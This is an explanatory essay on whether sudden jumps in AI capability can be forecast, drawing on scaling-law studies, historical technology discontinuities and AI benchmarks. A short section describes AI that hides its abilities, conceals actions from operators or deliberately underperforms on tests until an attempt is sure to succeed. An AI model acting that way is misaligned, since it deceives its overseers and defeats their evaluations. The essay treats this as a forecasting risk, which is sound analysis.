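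Large training runs are expensive, so developers want better forecasts, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes using small models to predict large ones as ubiquitous. Loss usually improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but whether that lets them predict a particular ability is much less certain.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse or improved suddenly. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. On one set of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved steadily while the performance of another's went up and down. The 39 per cent includes only tasks that closely followed one simple mathematical form, so some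 of the others might be predictable with a better one.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, had more success with a different form. They trained models in 130 experiments, the largest with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted the equation

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy after allowing for lucky guesses, C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose that ten times as much computation halves the left-hand side. Halving the logarithm of a number corresponds to taking the number's square root, so successive tenfold increases in computation would raise Q from 25 per cent to 50, then 71, then 84.

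They fitted the equation to runs that used less computation, then used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points on average across twelve tests, and by nearly 6 on school mathematics problems. However, they fitted the equation only to runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points, and they found the forecasts reliable only above a certain scale, which differed between tasks. The equation therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it has appeared. Predicting whether an ability is about to appear would require a forecast from models that still do no better than guessing.

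A model can improve while still failing every question on a test, so forecasters have looked for ways to measure progress that its score doesn't show. Reactor operators face the same difficulty when a core emits too few neutrons for their instruments to detect. They could bring the core towards criticality without seeing any change until the reaction was already growing, so they add a neutron source to get a reading.

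One way to predict when an ability will appear is to train models a little on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that, in school mathematics, such training made the ability appear in weaker models, and that the amount of training data determined how much earlier it appeared. By measuring this shift with different amounts of data, a developer can estimate the point at which a model should manage the task with only a few examples in its prompt.

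Another approach is to show the model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts the steps. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps once it has seen the ones before. They combined the model's token probabilities into 80 measures and chose those that had extrapolated best early in training.

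Patel and colleagues tested the method on saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B, fitting curves to the early part of its training and predicting its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The typical error over ten tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computation. The average slightly overstates the method's advantage, since it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. The tests were fairly easy and multiple-choice, and Patel and colleagues did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems or tasks in which a model acts on its own. The method also requires an expert's solution, which may not exist for something no human has done.

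Better technique can improve the small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no regular trend, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors compounded as they extrapolated further, much as Fermi's estimates from his test piles had been slightly off for k and more seriously off for height.

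Their paper also relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. But nobody may know what those abilities are until a model reaches that loss. A developer could forecast next year's loss precisely and still not know whether a model with that loss could break into a bank's computers.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most looked only at the first stage of training. Developers then train their models further and give them tools, which can change what the models can do. Forecasts have become good enough to show that some sudden abilities can be predicted, but the absence of a forecast is not yet a good reason to expect no sudden jump.

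### Abilities that nobody uses until they work

A prisoner digging an escape tunnel makes gradual progress that would be easy to measure, but has every reason to hide it. Nobody can escape through the tunnel until it is finished, so guards who judged the danger by counting escapes would see no sign of it before then.

Some dangerous uses of AI could have the same structure. Suppose a failed attempt loses 19 times as much as a successful one gains. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent, the point at which the expected gain (0.95 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19). Someone whose chance improved from 10 to 90 per cent would still not try. If they acted as soon as trying became worthwhile, the first attempt anyone saw would have about a 95 per cent chance of success.

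Yudkowsky's AI that acts only when it can fully conceal its actions is an extreme case. He also described an earlier stage, in which a weaker AI understands just enough to avoid some of the things its operators would object to. He expected most operators to be delighted that it had learned to behave. People would then see the precursor, but its improving behaviour would reassure them when it should worry them.

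Human attackers can cross such a threshold too. Yudkowsky noted that the attacks of September 11, 2001 could have happened without anyone first flying a small plane into a building and killing 100 people. If a person or a machine has a reason to wait, the absence of earlier incidents is only weak evidence that they lack the ability.

Testers can look for the ability directly instead of waiting for someone to use it. This is called elicitation, and it uses prompts, tools and further training to find out what a model can do at its best. It should work well for an ability that is merely unprofitable to use, and less well if a model deliberately performs badly.

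### What a precursor has to reveal, and to whom

A weak system can warn people about a strong one if it lets them measure something that changes before the dangerous result does. They also need some idea of the level at which the result will change, and enough readings to see a trend. If Fermi's team had measured their pile only every thirty layers, they would have had a single reading before it went critical.

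Commercial releases meet these conditions best for long tasks. Customers can give a model thousands of short jobs, count its mistakes and estimate how much longer a job its successor might complete. They can do this without the company's help, but they have to measure more than whether the model can finish the whole job today. Infrequent releases would still leave them with few measurements.

The useful evidence for forecasting abilities that appear suddenly during training is the loss, the token probabilities, saved versions of the model from earlier in training, and the results of smaller runs. A company can sell access to a finished model without disclosing any of this, so its researchers may have a fairly good forecast while its customers see only wrong answers.

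The gap is widest for AI that speeds up AI research. The closest equivalent to k is how much the company's models contribute to building better ones, and the evidence for that is in the company's experiments and staff records. Customers could use the released model every day without knowing whether the figure was 0.9 or 0.999. To find out, a regulator or outside inspector would need access to the company's research before the figure passed 1.

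## How often other technologies jumped, and who could see it coming

Chain reactions and long tasks show how gradual improvement can end in a jump, but not how often that happens. The largest attempt to find out is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues extended until 2020. They gathered historical records of measures such as building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives, and looked for discontinuities.

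### How the study measured a jump

The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the researchers would record a discontinuity of 95 years. They call a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large.

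These figures depend on how reliable the earlier trends were. Columbus's second voyage to America counts as a jump of 1,465 years of progress in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, although his ships averaged only 5.8 knots. AI Impacts attributes this to chance, a more experienced crew and the fact that Columbus was now trying to reach a place he had first found by accident. To separate out such cases, a researcher labelled a jump robust only if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

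*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them of more than a hundred. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun that Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

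Some famous inventions did not cause a clear jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin probably caused a moderate jump, but the records are too poor to be sure.

On average, 14 per cent of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. That fits Christiano's view that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but it allows for important exceptions.

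The size of a jump doesn't measure how much it surprised people. The method subtracts the time that has passed, so if a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's normal progress in a day, the researchers record no jump. Fast-moving technologies also get small figures. If performance doubles every year, a sudden tenfold gain is only about 3.3 years of progress. AI often improves that fast, so the lack of ten-year jumps in the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, is only mildly reassuring.

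The measured size of a jump can also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of about 400 years if ships had been growing exponentially. But the team estimated the trend from British warships, whose sizes fitted a steeper curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead counted the years until somebody built a longer ship. That happened in 1899, so by his measure the Great Eastern was 41 years early.

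### From a list of jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. They also preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. Grace's team therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound, although it may have missed some jumps in trends it studied only for short periods.

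Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He read a little about each and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the list. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes four technologies in 50, and rounded that up to about 10 per cent. Among technologies that did jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1 per cent a year.

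Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgements are rougher, and he admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two studies had eight subjects in common, and that the more careful study had found large, robust jumps in three of them. That suggested a rate above 32 per cent for broad fields. But a field such as robotics contains many technologies, so the rate for any single one could be much lower. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle the matter. If the true rate were 32 per cent, finding three jumps would be almost as likely as finding two.

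For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump at some time, with a yearly chance of 2 per cent if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He said he hadn't made this adjustment in a principled way. On those figures, the chance of a jump within any given ten years is 0.3 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent without the adjustment. The ten-year figure is more useful here than the 30 per cent, because what matters is a jump around the time AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Sempere also noted that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

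Grace found that trends tracking a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while all the others had 0.7. This may be because people often care less about one feature than about how well the whole product works. Similarly, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose gradually while passenger liners competed for an unofficial title, the Blue Riband, but in larger steps once aircraft held the record and fewer people were trying to break it. AI Impacts considers this weak evidence that jumps are more likely where people pay less attention.

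This supports Christiano's argument that heavy investment uses up the easy gains, provided the investment builds up gradually. The jump to nuclear weapons came partly from a sudden rise in spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on developing explosives.

Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A publicly visible jump may therefore be a useful warning of further rapid progress, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

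### Seven jumps and their forerunners

A count of jumps doesn't show who could have predicted them. One commenter on Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to people in Tokugawa Japan or to the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over centuries, but few people in Japan or the Aztec Empire could have seen this happen.

The table applies the same test to seven advances. It includes the practical aeroplane and public-key cryptography, which are not among AI Impacts' ten events, because they show that a developer can be years ahead of public knowledge.

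| Advance | Earlier version | Could outsiders see or buy it? | Did it point to the advance? | How long before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Shorter undersea cables | Yes, and customers used them | Yes, but experts disagreed about the distance | About 7 years |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Aircraft with less range | Yes | Yes, to anyone who followed both speed and range | About 11 years |
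| 90-kelvin superconductor, 1987 | A similar material that worked at about 30 kelvin | Yes, in published research | To a new class of materials, but not to the size of the jump | About 1 year |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Fission experiments, but no weaker nuclear bomb | At first, then secrecy set in | To the possibility, but not to the date | About 6 years |
| R-7 intercontinental missile, 1957 | The German V-2, then secret Soviet rockets | Only the V-2 | To the kind of weapon, but not to the date | About 13 years |
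| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | A secret British version | No | It would have, if anyone had known | No warning |
| Practical aeroplane, 1905 | The Wright brothers' machines of 1903 and 1904 | Passers-by could see them, but nobody could buy one | Yes, but few people believed the reports | Up to 2 years |

### Cables, aircraft and ceramics

Before 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. The first Atlantic cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours. For short messages, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* records a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. A ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks.

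Almost everything about the Atlantic cable project had happened in public. *The Story of the Atlantic Cable* (Bright, 1903) describes a 12-mile cable that worked in the Hudson River for several months in 1845 until ice broke it. In 1850 a line across the English Channel carried a few garbled words before a fisherman hauled it up. Its replacement, laid in 1851, was a lasting success, and within a few years customers could also send telegrams from England to Ireland and Belgium.

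These cables showed how valuable an Atlantic cable would be, but not whether it would work. The crossing was nearly 2,000 miles, and Bright says the longest cable in successful use was 110 miles. The Victorian Web lists a 300-mile line laid across the Black Sea in 1855, but it failed after the fall of Sebastopol. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, declared it mathematically impossible to lay a cable safely at Atlantic depths and said no signal could get through one that long.

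The cable's future engineer had already tested the second point. Between 1853 and 1855, according to American Heritage, he joined ten 200-mile circuits between London and Manchester and studied how signals travelled through all 2,000 miles. Like Fermi with his pile, he measured the doubtful quantity before the final attempt. Investors could judge the idea from late 1856, when the promoters opened subscription lists in Liverpool, Manchester and Glasgow and sold most of the £350,000 of shares within days. The public therefore had nearly two years' notice of this cable, during which an attempt to lay it failed in 1857.

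A large jump need not be a surprise. AI Impacts records the replacement cable of 1866 as a jump of 1,335 years, although New York had held a parade for the first cable eight years earlier. The researchers don't normally assume that a trend has sped up until they have seen two jumps in a row, so they still count the second cable as an enormous advance over ships.

The first non-stop Atlantic flight had even better forerunners. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend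 for ships. But a crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, so aircraft got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they had the range, the record rose by all 16 years of speed gains at once.

The Atlantic record alone gave no warning of the jump, but someone who also followed the speed and range of aircraft could have seen it coming and estimated its size. The Daily Mail had offered a large prize for the first flight across the Atlantic but suspended the contest during the First World War. Several teams were ready to compete when the war ended, which suggests that people in aviation thought the crossing was within reach.

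The jump in superconductors came with much less warning. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Their highest working temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists believed their theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature. The next year others found a related one that worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

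The 1986 ceramic was a true forerunner, and its discovery was public, but it wasn't far above the old trend. It was informative because nobody had expected such a material to superconduct at all. A specialist could reasonably have concluded that the supposed limit might be wrong and that related materials were worth testing, but nothing in the first result showed that the record would roughly triple within a year. Competition between laboratories helped bring out the forerunner and then left very little time between it and the jump.

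### Bombs, missiles and codes

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and no weaker nuclear bomb came before it.

Physicists had still given a public warning of sorts in 1939, when they published their work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in ordinary journals. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* cites papers in *Nature* and *Physical Review* and a February 1939 report from the news agency Science Service. In the *Nature* paper, a French team reported the release of the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. An informed reader could see, six years before a bomb existed, that one might be feasible.

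American physicists withheld nuclear research from publication during the war, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement asking for some of it to be released. Outsiders knew of the possibility but could no longer follow the progress at about the time it became most informative. For example, the public did not see the precise readings that Fermi's team got from the Chicago Pile in 1942.

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from foreign journals. According to the news site Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build its own. Flyorov had earlier helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and American physicists had not responded to the discovery. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak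 Science Books quotes a recollection by Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, that this lack of a response helped to convince the Soviets.

Flyorov was right, but the silence was ambiguous evidence, because physicists might have stopped publishing on fission to work on radar. Suppose, for illustration, that he had first put the chance of a secret bomb project at 10 per cent. If the silence was 90 per cent likely with a project and 30 per cent likely without one, his estimate should have risen to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent. That would justify an investigation but not prove that a project existed. He could draw this conclusion only because he knew the field well enough to notice that papers on fission were missing.

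The Soviet leadership had better evidence. In February 1941, Victor Maslov made a last attempt to persuade it to start a military nuclear programme. According to the summary accompanying Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, leading Moscow scientists strongly criticised the idea. Soon after Germany invaded that June, spies reported large British and American projects. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that these reports overturned an assumption that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The published science had been available to both sides of the argument for two years but had not changed the official view.

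Missiles were easier to forecast. The R-7, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in August 1957, cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, which AI Impacts records as a jump of about 500 years of progress. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be moving very fast when its engines stop to reach a distant target. Crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic requires roughly 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 had averaged 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the transatlantic speed record by a huge margin unless aircraft caught up first.

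Grace argues that people could have predicted this by watching rockets improve faster than aircraft. People already knew about the forerunner, the V-2, because Germany had fired it at London in 1944. But the Soviet Union developed its later rockets in secret, so the public had few recent measurements to extrapolate from. People could work out what an intercontinental missile would do long before they could tell when one would be ready. The Soviet Union announced its success within days, because a missile can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists.

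The owner of a secret code-making method has no such reason to announce it. People who wanted to exchange secret messages used to have to share a key safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely even if somebody intercepts everything they send. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way of doing this in 1976. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas a few years earlier, but the agency didn't acknowledge this publicly until 1997.

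Flyorov's method would have failed here because GCHQ had never published its research on codes, so nobody could notice that publication had stopped. The work also needed no test range or factory that a spy plane could photograph. Outside the agency, Ralph Merkle had found a crude forerunner, an inefficient way for two strangers to agree on a secret key, but few people understood it or liked it. Diffie apparently knew only that someone called Merkle thought the problem could be solved, and the disagreement kept Diffie working on it.

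### The Wright brothers

A poor early demonstration made the press less alert to the Wright brothers' later progress. Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. In 1904 they moved their experiments to a cow pasture beside an electric railway near Dayton, Ohio, and invited reporters to watch. On the first day the engine misfired and the aeroplane slid off the end of its track without taking off. At a second attempt it flew less than sixty feet, and none of the reporters came back.

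By October 1905 the Wright brothers could fly 24 miles and stay in the air for 38 minutes. Railway passengers who had seen the flights went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why the paper hadn't reported them. Its former city editor explained decades later, "We just didn't believe it." According to Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*, the most accurate eyewitness account appeared in a beekeeping journal.

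In January 1906 Scientific American treated the lack of news about the Wright brothers' flights as evidence against them. It asked whether such important experiments could have escaped the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". The magazine assumed that because many journalists wanted the story, one of them would have found and published it, which is very close to the argument that competition will reveal powerful AI. In fact, several journalists could have reported the flights but dismissed the story.

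Scientific American then sent questions to seventeen people who had reportedly seen the flights, and eleven replied. In April, it accepted in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) that the brothers had flown. Anyone could have obtained the evidence earlier by writing to Dayton.

By then the Wrights had made their claims much harder to check. They had stopped flying in October 1905 because they feared that competitors would copy their design. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, they refused to demonstrate the machine until a buyer signed a contract, although the buyer would owe nothing if it didn't perform as promised. A French delegation came to Dayton in 1906 and asked to see a flight, but the brothers offered photographs and witnesses instead. The delegation believed them and recommended a purchase, but the French government hesitated over the price.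 American officials kept replying as though the Wrights were asking for money to invent an aeroplane.

The Wright brothers received their patent in May 1906, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, but didn't fly again for two years. Their biographer Tom Crouch writes in Smithsonian magazine's *1908* that almost nobody realised at the start of 1908 that the age of winged flight had begun more than four years before. That January, Henry Farman won 50,000 francs in France by flying a circle of one kilometre. The Wrights had flown about 39 kilometres more than two years earlier, so anyone judging by public flights would have underestimated how far an aeroplane could fly by a factor of nearly forty.

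In 1908 the Wrights finally had contracts with the US Army and a French syndicate, and in August Wilbur flew before a crowd near Le Mans. Doubts about their claims soon disappeared. The brothers had been able to fly that well since 1905, but to the public the flight looked like a sudden advance. They had intended to sell their invention, and they kept it out of sight because they wanted good terms.

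### What kept some forerunners hidden

Whether outsiders could see a jump coming depended largely on who funded or rewarded the work. The telegraph company needed money from merchants and help from two governments, so it had to explain its plans publicly. The Atlantic fliers had to make their attempts public to win a newspaper's prize, and scientists have to publish the discovery of a new superconductor to get credit for it. The bomb, the missile and GCHQ's codes each had a single government as both backer and customer, and that government could inspect the work in secret.

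The Wrights fit this pattern only in part, because they paid for their own experiments and wanted to sell to several governments. They lacked a safe way to show their product, because they feared that a competitor who saw their aeroplane could build another. The telegraph's promoters lost little by letting rivals know what they were doing, because they had secured fifty-year exclusive landing rights along much of the North American coast. A developer is more likely to show an early version if rivals can't easily copy it or if the developer is protected from them in some other way.

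Sometimes a jump has not even a secret forerunner, because nobody wanted one. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, which AI Impacts records as a jump of 227 years in the altitude reached by man-made objects. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time. It was inaccurate and carried only a small payload, so it made sense only to an army that mainly wanted to frighten the people of Paris. Nobody had a competitive reason to build a version with half the range.

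Even when forerunners were public, outsiders needed to know which measurement mattered. The Atlantic flight and the telegraph both produced jumps in speed records, but the measurements to watch were aircraft range and whether a telegraph signal could survive 2,000 miles of wire. Deferring to authority was not much help, since Airy was wrong about the cable and physicists who relied on a Nobel-winning theory were wrong about superconductors.

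Seven chosen cases can't show how often secrecy hides a forerunner. A larger survey might not either, because historians can count only the secrets that have come out. A historian writing about public-key cryptography in 1990 would have credited the invention to the researchers who published it in 1976, and found no sign that anyone had invented it earlier in secret.

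## Whether earlier AI systems foreshadowed the large advances in AI

AI's history is easier to check than that of bombs or codes because researchers have tested successive systems on the same tasks and published the scores. For each large advance, those scores show how well publicly available systems already performed, what the public could have expected next, and how far the new system differed from that expectation.

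### Chess and photographs

Chess is the best example of early products giving warning of later advances. Shops sold chess computers for decades, and the Swedish Chess Computer Association played them against one another and published their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. AI Impacts found that the top rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. In that time the programs went from the level of a decent club player to far beyond the world champion, and they were on sale at every stage.

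IBM never sold Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it had public forerunners. Its predecessor Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996.

Image recognition made a bigger jump. In ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs, the winner's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, cut it to 16.4 per cent. That was a drop of 9.4 points, compared with 2.4 the year before. At the earlier rate it would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend, although two earlier contests are very little data from which to estimate a trend.

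Earlier results in the ImageNet contest gave no hint of AlexNet's large improvement in 2012, but earlier uses of convolutional neural networks, the technique behind it, did. Such networks were reading bank cheques in the 1990s, and in 2011 one from a Swiss laboratory recognised German traffic signs better than people did.

### Go and proteins

Before AlphaGo, people measured Go programs by the head start they needed to beat a professional. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, won with a nine-stone head start. In 2012 the commercial program Zen won with four stones. That gain of five stones in under four years suggested that programs would win without a head start in about 2015. But the best programs still needed four stones in 2013 and 2014, and anyone extrapolating from those years would not have expected an even game at all.

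AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a head start in October 2015. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a single-machine version had won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including the commercial programs Zen and Crazy Stone. DeepMind rated it nearly 1,000 Elo points above them, a gap at which the weaker side should win about one game in 300. Customers had no reason to expect such a strong program so soon, based on the products on sale.

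Published research was a better guide. In December 2014 a team that included DeepMind researchers described a network that predicted experts' moves and beat a well-known free program in 97 per cent of games without looking ahead. AlphaGo combined networks of this kind with the search methods that Zen already used. In their 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky thought it remarkable that so little new technology had broken the trend. Christiano disagreed, expecting that a plot of Elo against research spending would show no unusual jump, though he admitted he didn't know in much detail what had happened.

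DeepMind also kept the Fan Hui match quiet until January 2016, so the public learned of AlphaGo only about six weeks before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, in March.

The record is clearer for protein folding. Every two years, in a contest called CASP, research groups predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the measured shape. On the hardest group of proteins, the winner's median score had stayed at around 40 or below for a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

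AlphaFold was a large departure from a nearly flat trend. AlphaFold 2 was a smaller departure for an observer who had noticed that the trend had changed. Another gain of 19 points would have taken the score to about 78 in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 was roughly a year ahead of the new pace. But Yudkowsky recalled that it shocked the field "even after the previous shock of AlphaFold". This may be partly because DeepMind had redesigned the system almost completely, so the older program was a poor guide to the company's methods, although it was a good guide to its pace.

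Christiano guessed in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's value was "pretty small". Its makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry three years later. AlphaFold 2 is a difficult case for the view that useful systems first appear as products, because DeepMind sold neither the original AlphaFold nor AlphaFold 2 beforehand. The warning came from a scientific contest, and would have come even without a market for protein predictions.

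### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs in 2019, but it did very poorly on most practical tasks. Its translations from English into French scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary translation. GPT-3, released in 2020 and more than a hundred times as large, scored about 33 when given a few examples. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had removed most foreign-language pages from GPT-2's training text.

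In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published curves showing that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and GPT-3's loss later landed close to the extended curve. However, the curve did not predict how well GPT-3 would handle French or the many other things it could suddenly do from a few examples. Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 as a step where "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click".

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the ability that attracted its users had largely been on sale already to anyone willing to write a few lines of code. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 and to a version trained to follow instructions since early 2022. ChatGPT itself grew out of a model that had finished training months before its release. The jump was in the number of users, which reached an estimated 100 million within two months.

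### Christiano's forecast for coding assistants

Christiano made one forecast in 2021 that is specific enough to check. He suggested that the value of OpenAI's Codex would rise quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and spread to lots of programmers. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else but that", but they never agreed on terms.

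Starting from $10 million in 2021, annual doubling gives $80 million in 2024 and $320 million in 2026. The market soon grew faster than that. In July 2024 Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot, which originally ran on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025, six months after general release, and at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. One product was therefore earning about eight times the total that Christiano's figures give for the whole technology. Growth from $10 million to $2.5 billion takes eight doublings, or one about every seven months.

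Christiano was wrong about the rate, and Yudkowsky would have won the bet as he phrased it. Christiano was more accurate about the order of events. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and customers did get tools that finished a line, then tools that wrote a function, then agents that worked through a whole task. Claude Code's revenue rose abruptly, but rival assistants already had millions of users. Revenue is also a rough measure of ability. An agent that works for an hour uses far more paid computation than a tool that completes a line, so spending can rise sharply when customers change how they work.

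A forecast based on a correct belief in gradual progress can still give poor warning. For example, a government that had trusted Christiano's forecast would have expected coding assistants to be a niche business in 2026.

### Longer tasks

The longest-running measurements of current AI agents come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has each AI model attempt every task six times. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

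GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. The models usually work several times faster. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having an even chance on each.

The horizon has grown exponentially, but its doubling time has changed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the first three doubling times in this table. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last, which comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

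| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for a larger leap in 2025, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by August. Developers had greatly expanded their training, but he saw no very large jump. Faisal reports that by the end of 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

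Extending the long-run trend from GPT-5 over the thirteen months to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was setting records, would have predicted a horizon of about 8 hours. A 40-hour week is five times as long, and reaching it at that rate would have taken another 16 months. The faster 2025 trend would have predicted about 17 hours, an error of only five months. The calculation is crude because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that public models gave fair warning to anyone who kept updating the trend.

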